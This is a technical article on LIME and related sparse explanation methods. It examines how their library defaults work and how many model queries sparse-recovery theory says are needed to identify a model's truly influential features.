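# How reliably sparse explanations such as LIME identify a model's influential features

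## What does a sparse explanation say about a model?

A sparse explanation is a short list of the parts of an input that mattered most to one output of a machine-learning model. For a film review that a classifier rates as positive, the list might contain three words, each with a number beside it. For a photograph, it might contain five patches of the picture. Leaving out the rest of the input makes the explanation sparse and readable. The best-known method for producing such lists is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier.

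People act on the features that an explanation lists. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. In another experiment, they deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted it before seeing explanations, and three did afterwards. The explanations were useful in both cases because they listed the right features, but wrong lists would have looked just as convincing and misled the same readers.

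### Features, masks and queries

LIME treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Sometimes this is necessary because a company offers only an interface to its model, and sometimes it is a choice. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analysed a simplified, one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. They concluded that LIME and similar external methods captured more useful information than attention weights, which are internal numbers that many researchers read as a record of which words the model used.

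A feature here is a unit of the input that an explanation can include, and d is the number of features. Features need not be the quantities that the model computes with. For example, a text classifier may work on long vectors of numbers while the explanation lists words. For images, the usual feature is a super-pixel, a connected patch of similar pixels, and for tables it is a column whose value falls in a certain range. The choice of features limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No list of super-pixels can explain that label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

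A mask, written z, is a list of d zeros and ones, one for each feature, that describes an altered copy of the input. A one keeps the feature and a zero removes or replaces it, so the mask of all ones is the original input. A word can simply be deleted, but a patch of an image must be replaced with something. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) lists a black patch, a blurred copy and the patch's average colour as common replacements. A query is one evaluation of the model on one altered input, and n is the number of queries. An input with 30 features has more than a billion possible masks, so n is nearly always a tiny fraction of that total.

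The explanation itself comes from a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box on these altered inputs. It is usually linear:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Each weight is the amount by which the surrogate's output rises when the corresponding feature is kept rather than removed. The features with nonzero weight form the support, and the surrogate is sparse when the support is small. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that LIME shares this linear form with several other methods. The methods differ in how they compute the weights.

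### LIME as Ribeiro and colleagues published it

The user supplies an input, a model and a number K, the length of the explanation. For each mask, LIME randomly picks how many features to keep and then randomly picks which ones. It builds the altered input from the mask, queries the model and records the output, typically the probability of one class.

Next, each answer gets a weight according to how closely the altered input resembles the original. The weight is

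π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

where D is a distance between the two and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight fades. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text, which measures the angle between two vectors, and ordinary Euclidean distance for images. This weighting is where the "local" in LIME comes from. A complicated model may have no decent linear imitation over all inputs and still have one near the input in question.

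Ideally, LIME would find the linear surrogate with the smallest weighted squared error among all those with at most K nonzero weights. That means searching through sets of features, and Ribeiro and colleagues call the direct problem intractable. They instead use a two-stage procedure called K-Lasso. The Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. When the penalty is heavy enough, every weight is zero. As the penalty decreases, features enter the regression, with the most useful usually among the first. LIME follows this path until it has K features. It then drops the penalty and refits the K weights by weighted least squares, because the penalty makes the Lasso's nonzero weights too small.

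Querying the model takes up almost all of the computing time. With 5,000 queries, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. For their experiments with simulated users, the researchers raised the number of queries to 15,000 and set K to 10.

K, the number of features the explanation lists, can differ from k, the number that really matter to the prediction. The user chooses K, usually to keep the explanation readable, but nobody knows k. If K is larger than k, the list has room for features that do not matter, and if K is smaller, it must leave out some that do.

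### LIME as people run it

The software that most people use departs from the published algorithm at its most distinctive step, the selection of features. According to the documentation of the LIME library, the default surrogate is a ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. This shrinks the weights but sets none of them exactly to zero, so a separate rule has to select the features. The default rule, "auto", depends on K. For K up to 6, the library uses forward selection, adding one feature at a time. For larger K, it fits a regression on all d features, multiplies each weight by the feature's value in the original input, and keeps the K features with the largest absolute products. The Lasso path is still available as an option. R-universe's *Package 'lime'*, the manual for the R version, gives the same "auto" rule.

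TensorWatch's *def explain_instance_with_data()*, a copy of the LIME routine in a Microsoft debugging tool, confirms that LIME selects the features first and then fits a weighted ridge regression, with penalty constant 1, to only those features. Because K defaults to 10 for text and tables, an ordinary run doesn't use the Lasso. It selects features by fitting a regression to all of them and keeping only 10. A theorem about the Lasso therefore applies to the 2016 algorithm and the optional setting, but not automatically to the explanations most users have seen.

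The remaining defaults vary with the kind of data.

| | Text | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | a distinct word | a column staying in its quartile | a super-pixel |
| How masks arise | random number of words deleted, then a random choice of which | one of four ranges drawn at random for each column | each patch kept with probability one half |
| Queries (n) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
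| Distance | cosine | Euclidean | cosine |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.75√d | 0.25 |
| Features kept (K) | 10 | 10 | 100,000, in effect all |

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how LIME's code handles tables. The library divides each numerical column into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the data. To create an altered row, it picks a range at random for each column, then draws a value from within that range. The mask has a one wherever the range matches that of the original row. A feature is therefore a statement such as "alcohol lies between 12 and 13", and even a "kept" column gets a new value from within its range. The library also samples each column independently, even when the columns are strongly correlated in real data.

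These settings are less local than the name suggests. On average, an altered row keeps only a quarter of its columns in their original ranges. Under the weighting formula that Garreau and von Luxburg give, with the documented kernel width, a row in which every column has moved still has about 41% of the weight of an unaltered one. The text version reduces the weight of altered samples more sharply. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, note that the code multiplies cosine distance by 100, so the width of 25 is effectively 0.25. By their formula, a text that has lost half its words keeps about half the full weight, and one that has lost three quarters keeps about 14%. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and in one of their examples the coefficient of the word "came" changed from negative to positive as the width grew.

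The ridge penalty, by contrast, has little effect for text and tables. Its constant is 1, against a sum of squared errors over 5,000 queries, and both analyses treat the result as ordinary least squares. The penalty begins to matter when the kernel is very narrow, because the weights of most queries then fall close to zero. Defaults also differ between packages. The documented LIME routine in Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, draws only 50 altered inputs by default, so two people who report using LIME may differ a hundredfold in n.

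### KernelSHAP, a dense relative

KernelSHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), keeps the masks and the linear surrogate but drops the penalty and changes how the masks are weighted. A mask that keeps s of the d features gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of masks of that size. With four features, the weight is 0.25 for masks that keep one or three and 0.125 for masks that keep two. The empty and full masks get infinite weight. As *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains, this forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both, so the feature weights must add up to the difference between the two outputs. When the surrogate is fitted over all masks, its feature weights equal the Shapley values from game theory, which give each feature its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added.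 The method gives every feature a weight and doesn't push small ones to zero, so a user who wants a short list has to shorten the full one.

### What the weights aim at

Two runs of LIME on the same input draw different masks and so return different weights. The differences shrink as the number of queries grows. Garreau and von Luxburg proved for tabular data, and Mardaoui and Garreau for text, that with enough queries the fitted weights are, with high probability, close to a fixed vector. Both proofs assume a model with bounded outputs and a least-squares fit on all d features, without a selection step. The fixed vector depends on the model, the input and the settings, but not on which masks were drawn. Its entries, the target weights, minimize the average of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over all possible masks, where f(z) is the model's output on the altered input.

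In the simplest setting the target weights have a plain reading. For tables with p ranges per column and a kernel so wide that all queries count equally, Garreau and von Luxburg show that the target weight of a feature is

p/(p − 1) × (average output when the feature is kept − average output overall)

The overall average mixes the "kept" and "replaced" cases in proportions 1/p and 1 − 1/p, so the expression reduces to the average output with the feature kept minus the average output with it replaced. A target weight is an average over many altered inputs, most of which also differ from the original in several other places. The misfit is the part of the model's output that no linear surrogate can reproduce, and it remains however large n becomes.

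### Three meanings of "influential"

When someone reads that a word was influential, they may have any of three things in mind.

- **Nonzero target weight.** The word would keep a place in the surrogate even after unlimited queries. This is the sense in which LIME itself can be right or wrong.
- **Dependence.** The model's output depends on the word at all: there are two inputs that differ only in that word and receive different outputs. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode has this in mind.
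- **Effect of removal.** Taking this word out of this input, and leaving everything else alone, changes the prediction. A rejected applicant who asks what tipped the decision probably means something like this.

Sarpong and Commey's survey formalizes dependence and removal. One axiom requires a method to give a score of zero to any feature on which the function does not depend. Another requires a nonzero score for a feature if an input and a reference differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The survey also describes occlusion, which measures removal directly by taking the output on the original input and subtracting the output with the feature replaced. This takes one query per feature, plus one for the original.

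Some links between the meanings hold by logic or by proof. If removing a feature changes the output, the model depends on it. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that tabular LIME without feature selection has a target weight of zero for every feature the model does not use, so a nonzero target weight in that setting implies dependence. The reverse implications can fail, for instance when two features can substitute for each other and removing either one alone does not change the output. The effect of removing a feature also depends on what replaces it. Sarpong and Commey explain the output at (1, 1) of a model that multiplies two numbers. With a reference of (0, 0), the Shapley values split the credit evenly. With a reference of (1, 0), only the second number changes, and the path-based method they use there gives it all the credit.

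### A four-word example

Suppose a classifier returns the probability that the review "superb film, weak ending" is positive. The review has d = 4 words, and the output depends only on k = 2 of them, "superb" and "weak". The 16 masks, written in word order, therefore produce only four different outputs. The last column gives the output of the best linear surrogate when all 16 masks are weighted equally.

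| Masks | Words that matter | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111, 1110, 1011, 1010 | both kept | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| 1101, 1100, 1001, 1000 | only "superb" kept | 0.90 | 0.925 |
| 0111, 0110, 0011, 0010 | only "weak" kept | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 0101, 0100, 0001, 0000 | neither kept | 0.50 | 0.475 |

The target weight of "superb" is the average output with the word, 0.75, minus the average without it, 0.30, which gives 0.45. For "weak", the same calculation gives 0.35 − 0.70 = −0.35. "Film" and "ending" get exactly zero. The model also contains a small interaction, in which "superb" adds 0.5 when "weak" is present and only 0.4 when it is absent. No set of four weights can express this interaction, so the surrogate misses every output by 0.025.

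All three meanings identify the same two words, although the numbers can differ from one meaning to another. Both words have nonzero target weights, the output depends on both, and removing either one from the full review changes the prediction. Without "superb" it drops from 0.60 to 0.10, and without "weak" it rises to 0.90.

| | superb | film | weak | ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target weight, all masks equal | 0.45 | 0 | −0.35 | 0 |
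| Target weight, each missing word halving a mask's weight | 0.467 | 0 | −0.333 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Original output minus output without the word | 0.50 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Fitted weight from six queries | 0.45 | −0.025 | −0.35 | −0.025 |

Favouring nearby masks moves the target weights towards the effects of removal, and they converge on 0.50 and −0.30 as the kernel narrows further. Locality therefore changes both what LIME estimates and how well a straight line fits.

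The last row comes from an equally weighted least-squares fit to six masks: 1111, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 and 0101. The model makes no errors and its outputs contain no random noise. The fit still gives small negative weights to "film" and "ending", which have no effect on the output, because six masks are too few to keep the misfit from affecting those weights. A user who asks for two words still gets the right ones, but a user who asks for three also gets "film" or "ending", with nothing in its weight to show that the word has no effect.

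For a real model, there are too many masks to list, and two questions about the named features remain open. The first is whether the fitted weights are close to the target weights. This depends on n, d, k and the size of the misfit, and the theory of sparse signal recovery is relevant to how many queries are enough. The second is whether the target weights reflect influence in the sense the reader cares about. More queries cannot help with this question, because the target weights are already what an unlimited number of queries would give.

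## When can a few important features be found from few measurements?

Sparse recovery is the statistical problem of finding which few of many unknown weights differ from zero, using a limited number of measurements. It arose in fields such as medical imaging and genomics, where measurements are expensive and researchers expect only a few pixels or genes to matter. In matrix form, the measurements are

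y = Zw + e

For explanations, each row of Z is the mask for one query, and each column is a feature. The list y holds the model's n answers, w holds the target weights, and e is the part of the answers that the weights can't account for. Subtracting the averages removes the constant w₀. Support recovery means identifying exactly the k features with nonzero weights.

Textbooks treat e as random noise, such as sensor noise. A black-box model normally gives the same answer to the same query, so here e is the misfit. The misfit has no overall correlation with any single feature, because otherwise a different weight for that feature would fit better. But it depends on the mask, so repeating a query doesn't average it away.

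### Counting the possible answers

If five of 100 features matter, there are C(100, 5) = 75,287,520 possible sets of five. If each query returned only yes or no, n queries could produce at most 2ⁿ different sequences of answers, so a method relying on those answers could identify at most 2ⁿ different sets. To always find the right set, it would need at least log₂ C(100, 5) ≈ 26.2 queries, which rounds up to 27. If five of 1,000 features mattered, it would need at least 43.

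log₂ C(d, k) lies between k log₂(d/k) and k log₂(2.72d/k). It grows roughly in proportion to the number of important features, k, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features, d. Multiplying d by ten adds about 3.3 bits per important feature, so a few measurements might be enough.

The limit from counting yes-or-no answers doesn't apply to a model that returns a probability, because one number can carry many bits. A probability with six decimals has about a million possible values, or about 20 bits. As an extreme case, suppose ten features are known to have weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, except that some of the weights have been set to zero. A single query that includes all ten features returns the sum of the remaining weights, and the binary digits of that sum show which weights are nonzero.

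Even without such prior knowledge, k + 1 noise-free answers would be enough to identify the support for any d if the entries of Z came from a continuous distribution such as the normal distribution. A wrong set of k columns would reproduce all k + 1 answers with probability zero. Finding the right set might still require trying every set of k columns.

Masks of zeros and ones need enough queries to separate every pair of features. If two features are kept and removed together in every query, no method can tell which one mattered. Katende (2025), in *Counterfactual Operator Relevance for PDE Discovery*, a paper on finding the equations behind physical data, calls this problem aliasing and proves that it can make exact support recovery impossible. If each feature is kept independently with probability one half, a given pair coincides in all n masks with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 1,000 features,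 there are 499,500 pairs, so the expected number that coincide is about 0.5 after 20 random masks and 0.0005 after 30.

Noise makes the counting bound matter because it limits how many bits each answer can carry. In the four-word review, the misfit was 0.025 in either direction, so a probability has only about 20 distinguishable levels, or 4.3 bits. Getting the 26 bits then takes at least seven answers, whereas two would be enough if each answer were noise-free to six decimal places.

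The number of measurements needed also depends on w_min, the smallest absolute value among the nonzero weights. Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, studied a support drawn at random from all C(d, k) candidates, with normally distributed entries in Z and noise of variance 1. No method is reliable, however long it runs, when n is below a constant times ln(d/k)/w_min², so halving the smallest weight quadruples this minimum. A search through all supports succeeds once n exceeds a constant times the larger of k ln(d/k) and ln(d − k)/w_min².

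### What the Lasso needs

The Lasso avoids the search through all supports. It picks the weights that minimize

(1/2n) ‖y − Zw‖² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The simplest case has uncorrelated columns, all scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The Lasso then takes the average product of each column with the answers, moves it towards zero by λ, and sets it to exactly zero if it was already within λ. Two of the three conditions for success can be read off from this.

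The penalty λ must be large enough to remove the features that don't matter. Each of these d − k features correlates with the noise by chance, typically by about √(v/n), where v is the variance of the noise. The largest of these correlations is near √(2v ln(d − k)/n), and λ must exceed it. In the limit of large problems, *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (Wainwright, 2006) requires nλ²/ln(d − k) to grow without bound. The ln(d − k) term is also why the number of queries depends on the logarithm of d.

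The same penalty also shrinks the weights that matter, so the smallest of them, w_min, must be large enough to stay nonzero. In Wainwright's analysis, (λ + √(ln k/n))/w_min must go to zero. For example, with d = 1,000, k = 5, n = 1,000 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the accidental correlations reach about 0.012. λ has to be at least that large, so true weights smaller than this tend to be set to zero as well.

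The third condition concerns the masks. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, call it the irrepresentable condition. Let C = ZᵀZ/n be the correlation matrix of the columns, S the set of important features and N the rest. The condition is

|C_NS (C_SS)⁻¹ sign(w_S)| ≤ 1 − η

for every feature in N, with some slack η greater than zero. In words, regress an unimportant feature on the important ones and add up the coefficients, flipping the sign of any whose true weight is negative. The total must stay below 1 in absolute value. Above 1, the unimportant feature can stand in for several important ones at a lower total penalty. Zhao and Yu proved that, for fixed d and k, the condition is sufficient as n grows and, apart from a borderline case, necessary. When it fails, no choice of λ and no amount of data makes the Lasso reliable.

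They illustrated the failure with three variables and 1,000 observations. The answers depended only on x₁ and x₂, and x₃ was ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ plus some independent noise. With true weights of 2 and 3, the two ⅔ coefficients add up to 4/3, so the condition fails. The Lasso picked x₃ first and never dropped it. With weights of −2 and 3, the opposite signs make the coefficients cancel, and the Lasso correctly picked x₁ and x₂.

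In the first case, with unlimited data and a small penalty λ, the Lasso's weights are 2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ and 3λ, so x₃ gets exactly zero only if there is no penalty. With K = 2, the 2016 version of LIME would stop its Lasso path at x₃ and x₂, and the refit would give them weights of 2.4 and 1.4. The explanation would rank x₃ first, although it has no effect, and omit x₁. Forward selection, the library's default for short lists, chooses the same wrong pair. Ordinary least squares on all three variables gives weights of 2, 3 and 0, so keeping the two largest correctly selects x₁ and x₂.

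Such failures are common when nobody controls the correlations. Zhao and Yu ran 1,000 trials on each of 100 random designs with d = 32, k = 5 and n = 100. Of these designs, 33 met the condition. The correct pattern of signs and zeros nearly always appeared somewhere on the Lasso path when the total was below 0.8, and almost never when it was above 1.3. In another simulation, they drew random correlation matrices with one feature in eight important. The condition held for 83% of the matrices at d = 32 but for under 20% at d = 256.

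### How many queries are enough for the Lasso

When the entries of Z are independent draws from the bell curve, there is a sharp answer. Wainwright proved that the Lasso switches from failure to success near

n = 2k ln(d − k) + k + 1

If n exceeds this threshold by any fixed percentage, the probability of finding the exact support, with the right signs, goes to one as the problem grows, provided the penalty and the smallest weight meet their conditions. If n falls short by a fixed percentage, the probability goes to zero. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 features, the success rate rose steeply around the predicted point, and more steeply for the larger problems.

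For k = 5, the numbers are as follows. The last column assumes a computer that can test a million candidate supports per second.

| Features (d) | Possible supports | Bits to learn | Lasso threshold (n) | Time to try every support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 million | 26 | 52 | 75 seconds |
| 1,000 | 8.3 trillion | 43 | 75 | 95 days |
| 10,000 | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 60 | 98 | 26,000 years |

Increasing the number of features a hundredfold less than doubles the number of queries needed. However, 52 queries may not be enough for an actual run with 100 features, because the theorem describes a limit in which k also grows. At k = 5, the formula gives only the approximate number of queries at which success becomes likely.

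*High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) proves that the threshold stays the same even when most entries in each row of Z are zero and the rest are normally distributed. Correlated columns do change it. They multiply the leading term in the number of queries that Wainwright's theorem guarantees to be enough by C_max/(η²C_min). C_max is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and C_min is the smallest eigenvalue among the important features alone. Halving the slack η quadruples this term.

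### Approximate weights followed by a cut-off

A user who only wants the large weights can make do with a weaker condition on Z. When n is smaller than d, there are always changes to the weights that leave every prediction the same, so the weights can't be determined in general. The restricted eigenvalue condition rules out such changes only where they would mislead the Lasso. It asks that

(1/n) ‖ZΔ‖² ≥ κ ‖Δ‖²

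for some κ > 0 and for every change Δ whose total absolute size outside the true support is at most three times its total inside. Katende restates the standard result. If no column has an average product with e larger than λ/2, the Lasso's weights lie within B = 4λ√k/κ of the true ones in Euclidean distance. Dropping all weights below a cut-off of B then gives exactly the right support, provided that every true weight exceeds 2B.

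The three-variable example passes this test even though it fails the irrepresentable condition. With λ = 0.1 and unlimited data, the Lasso's weights are 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3, so any cut-off between 0.3 and 1.7 keeps the right pair. The bound shows that recovery is possible under weaker conditions, but it would be a poor guide to choosing a cut-off. With κ = 0.057, it allows an error of 9.9 in this example, while the actual error is 0.52.

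This result is useful for explanations because it doesn't require e to be random. Katende's version explicitly includes model mismatch in e. The result applies to a surrogate's misfit as long as the average product of the misfit with each column is small, which it will be with enough independently drawn masks.

### Least squares

Ordinary least squares has no penalty to favor sparse solutions, so it needs at least as many independent measurements as features to have a unique solution. With only slightly more, its estimates are erratic. If the features are uncorrelated and normally distributed with variance 1, each fitted weight has variance v/(n − d − 1), where v is the noise variance, n the number of queries and d the number of features. With 100 features, this is v/9 for 110 queries and about v/4,900 for 5,000. The number of queries must therefore grow in proportion to d, even if only five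 features matter. With 10,000 features, least squares needs more than 10,000 queries, while the Lasso threshold is 98.

Least squares has an advantage over the Lasso when queries are plentiful. Zhao and Yu point out that when the number of features d is fixed, least squares followed by a suitable cut-off finds the support without the irrepresentable condition. In their large-sample simulations, the Lasso did no better than this method, even when the condition held. The Lasso seemed to do better only when data were scarce.

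LIME's defaults usually provide plenty of queries for the number of features. A review with 200 distinct words gets 5,000 queries, or 25 per word. With that many queries, sparse recovery is of little need, and the common practice of fitting all the features and keeping those with the largest weights is reasonable. Captum's default is 50 queries. For the same review, that is too few for least squares to have a unique solution, and it is below even the Lasso threshold for five important words, which is 59.

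### What exhaustive search could do with fewer queries

Trying all the supports and keeping the one with the smallest squared error is slower than the Lasso but can work with fewer measurements. Gamarnik and Zadik (2017), in *High-Dimensional Regression with Binary Coefficients. Estimating Squared Error and the Phase Transition*, analysed the case where every nonzero weight equals 1. They found a sharp change at

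n* = 2k ln d / ln(1 + 2k/v)

The best-fitting set of k features is almost entirely correct with more than n* measurements and almost entirely wrong with fewer. The denominator grows as the noise shrinks, so less noise means fewer measurements are needed. With d = 1,000 and k = 5, the formula gives 29 measurements for v = 1 and 15 for v = 0.1. The Lasso threshold is 75 in both cases. These figures are rough because this result, too, is about large problems.

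No efficient method is known to work in general when the number of measurements n is between n* and a constant times k ln d. *Sparse high-dimensional linear regression* (Gamarnik and Zadik, 2022) gives reason to think that this gap is real. It proves that the Lasso fails in the lower part of this range for a wide span of penalties, including the standard choice. The Lasso's error there is at least exp(k ln d/(5n)) times the noise level, which grows quickly as n falls.

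The other reason is that, in this range, the sets of features that fit almost as well as the best one share either less than a fifth of their members with the true support or more than a quarter. A search that swaps one feature at a time can start among the sets with less overlap and be able to reach the others only through sets that fit worse. Once n exceeds a large enough multiple of k ln d, this gap in overlap disappears. Gamarnik and Zadik proved that a search of this kind then finds the true support from any starting point, as long as the noise isn't too large.

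*The Franz-Parisi Criterion and Computational Trade-offs in High Dimensional Statistics* (2022) adds evidence from the related task of detecting whether the answers contain any sparse signal. Recovering most of the support is at least as hard as detecting the signal. The paper proves that a broad class of detection tests, based on low-degree polynomials, fails below a certain number of measurements. For very sparse signals, that number is about 2k ln d, close to the Lasso threshold. Low-degree failure is a common sign that no fast method exists, but it isn't a proof. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) presents a problem where low-degree tests fail even though a fast method exists.

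The known difficulties are greater for an arbitrary Z, which may be badly correlated. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes lower bounds for sparse regression that rest on an NP-hard covering problem, which nobody expects to have a fast general solution. *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos, 2025) gives a fast algorithm that predicts accurately for any Z if the support is random. But the number of measurements it needs grows with k⁴ ln d, which is too many to close the gap that Gamarnik and Zadik describe, and accurate prediction doesn't guarantee the right list of features.

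Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress that a statistician usually has no control over Z. An explainer draws the masks itself, so it can avoid the bad cases. The gap that remains for well-behaved random designs is small for explanations. At d = 1,000 and k = 5, it is the difference between a few dozen queries and 75, while LIME sends 5,000 by default for text. Correlated masks and a large misfit are more likely to cause problems.

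### Do an explainer's masks meet the conditions?

Image explanations come closest to meeting the theory's assumptions. LIME keeps each patch with probability one half, independently of the others, so the columns of Z are uncorrelated except by chance. The irrepresentable condition then holds by the widest possible margin once n is large enough. Zhao and Yu show that the condition holds if every pairwise correlation is below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/9 for k = 5. With 100 patches, and so 4,950 pairs, it takes roughly 1,500 queries to bring the largest chance correlation below 1/9. This is far above the threshold of 52 because the test covers even the worst arrangement of correlations, which random masks almost never produce.

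LIME's text masks are dependent because the number of deleted words is random, and each word is more likely to be deleted when that number is high. If the number is drawn evenly between one and d, the correlation between any two words in a long text is close to 1/3, three times the limit of 1/9. The condition still holds, because a separate result by Zhao and Yu covers correlations that are positive and the same for every pair. The slack in the worst case is 2/(k + 2), which is 0.29 for five important words and 0.17 for ten. With these correlations, 100 words and k = 5, Wainwright's formula gives a guarantee only from about 28,000 queries. That figure is probably far too cautious, but the theory gives no guarantee at 5,000.

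Other kinds of dependence violate the condition. Suppose an explainer lists two-word phrases alongside single words, and each word is kept with probability one half. The phrase "truly superb" is present only when both words are kept. With all columns scaled to the same variance, regressing the phrase on the two words gives coefficients of 0.58 each, for a total of 1.15, which is above the condition's limit of 1. If each word separately raises the model's output and the phrase adds no further effect, the Lasso can still select the phrase, no matter how many queries are used.

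For tables, LIME draws each column's range independently, so the masks themselves are uncorrelated. An explainer that draws realistic rows instead, in which income and loan size rise together, gives up this protection. Binning causes two further problems even when the draws are independent:

- The same mask can produce different answers, because even a "kept" column gets a new value. This adds random noise to the misfit.
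- Some columns hardly vary. If 99% of the altered rows leave a column in its original range, only about 50 of 5,000 queries say anything about replacing it. Scaled to variance 1, its weight is a fifth of what it would be for a column kept half the time. Because the required n depends on 1/w_min², finding it can take 25 times as many queries.

Weighting queries by closeness can also reduce the effective sample size. A weighted fit is roughly equivalent to one with (Σπ)²/Σπ² equally weighted queries, where π is each query's weight. Suppose masks keep each word with probability one half and every missing word halves the weight, as in one row of the four-word example. The features remain uncorrelated under these weights, but each word in the text reduces the effective sample by 10%. For a text of 50 words, 5,000 queries are then equivalent to about 26, which is fewer than the number of words.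 LIME's default weights for tables are so nearly equal that they barely reduce the effective sample. A user who narrows the kernel to make an explanation more local may need many more queries to make it reliable. Weights based on other distances, such as the cosine distance for text, can also introduce correlations between features that the masks didn't have.

All of these results assume that w is sparse. This assumption is natural for a gene study in which most genes play no part, and some explainers make it explicitly. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) assumes sparse weights when analysing Lasso recovery for its surrogates of neural networks. But the target weights of a black-box model need not be sparse. They may include a few large weights and a long tail of small ones, in which case k has no definite value, w_min is close to zero, and the number of queries needed to recover the exact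 support has no useful limit. Finding the few large weights is still possible, but the tail acts as additional noise for any method that leaves it out.

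## Is there a limit that no masking method can beat?

The Lasso thresholds describe one algorithm, so a better algorithm might succeed with fewer queries. The counting bound applies to every algorithm, but only when the answers are yes or no. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) look for a limit that covers all masking methods and real-valued answers. They treat the search for influential features as communication over a noisy channel and derive a query count below which every method fails and above which the best method succeeds. The lower limit holds after some repairs, but the claim that the best method succeeds above it does not.

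### The explanation as a message

In information theory, a sender passes a message through a channel that distorts it, and a receiver tries to decode the result. Every channel has a capacity, measured in bits per use. Reliable communication is possible at any rate below capacity but not above it.

Karakaya and Ercetin cast the support S as the message, the masks as the channel's inputs and the model's answers as its outputs. The explainer is the receiver. There is no real sender, because the explainer draws the masks without knowing which features matter. If all supports of size k are equally likely beforehand, the message holds H(S) bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible supports. The explanation rate is H(S)/n, the number of bits that each query must supply on average. The capacity is

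C = the largest possible value of I(w; y | z)

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the weights w from seeing the answer y to the mask z. "Largest" means over all ways of drawing the masks. When the answers are linear in the mask, with normally distributed signal and noise, the information from one mask is

I = ½ log₂(1 + variance of the signal / variance of the noise)

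A signal that varies three times as much as the noise therefore gives one bit per query.

The impossibility theorem states that at rates above C, the probability of naming a wrong support is at least 1 − e^(−An) for some positive constant A, whatever the masks and decoding method. This probability approaches 1 as the number of queries grows with the rate held fixed. The possibility theorem states that at rates below C, the error of an exhaustive search through all supports goes to zero if the masks are drawn independently at random and every mask has some chance of appearing.

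Two conditions on the number of queries follow:

- **Sparse explanations:** n must exceed about (k/C) log₂(d/k).
- **Dense explanations:** n must exceed about (d/C) log₂(B/δ), where the weights lie between −B and B and the user wants each of them to a precision of δ.

Karakaya and Ercetin use the contrast to explain why LIME can need fewer queries than KernelSHAP. Both conditions are a little weaker than they look, because C also grows with the size of the problem. If every weight has variance 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, the capacity for dense weights is 6.6 bits at d = 100 and 10.0 bits at d = 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in d raises the dense bound only 67-fold. In the sparse case, C grows with the logarithm of k, so the bound is of order k log(d/k)/log k. Jin, Kim and Rao (2010) had already proved a necessary condition of that order in *Support Recovery of Sparse Signals*.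 *Number of Measurements in Sparse Signal Recovery* (2009) used the channel analogy even earlier, mapping support recovery to a communication problem.

### A simulation with 12 features

Karakaya and Ercetin tested their theory on a problem small enough for exhaustive search, with d = 12 and k = 2. In each trial they picked two features at random, drew their weights from a normal distribution with variance 1, drew random masks, and computed linear answers with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The data came from exactly the kind of model the theory assumes.

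Three methods used the same data. The exhaustive search tried all 66 pairs of features and kept the best-fitting one. The Lasso and ordinary least squares each fitted all 12 features and kept the two with the largest absolute weights. Karakaya and Ercetin also estimated by simulation how much information all n answers together carry about w. Their benchmark was the smallest n at which this information exceeds H(S).

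The exhaustive search began to succeed near the benchmark. The Lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed the most. Karakaya and Ercetin call the range between the search and the Lasso an algorithmic gap, where there is enough data but the usual method still fails. The ranking is expected, but the search's agreement with the benchmark is harder to interpret because the benchmark measures the wrong quantity.

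### Information about weights is not information about features

Identifying one of the 66 possible pairs takes 6.04 bits. When the mask keeps all 12 features, the answer is the sum of the two nonzero weights plus noise. The sum has variance 2 and the noise has variance 0.01, so the answer gives ½ log₂ 201 = 3.83 bits of information about w. No other mask gives more, which makes the capacity 3.83 bits under Karakaya and Ercetin's definition.

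All of that information is about the sum of the weights. The answer has the same distribution whichever two features matter, so it carries no information about the support. Repeating the query a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of the sum but leave all 66 pairs equally likely.

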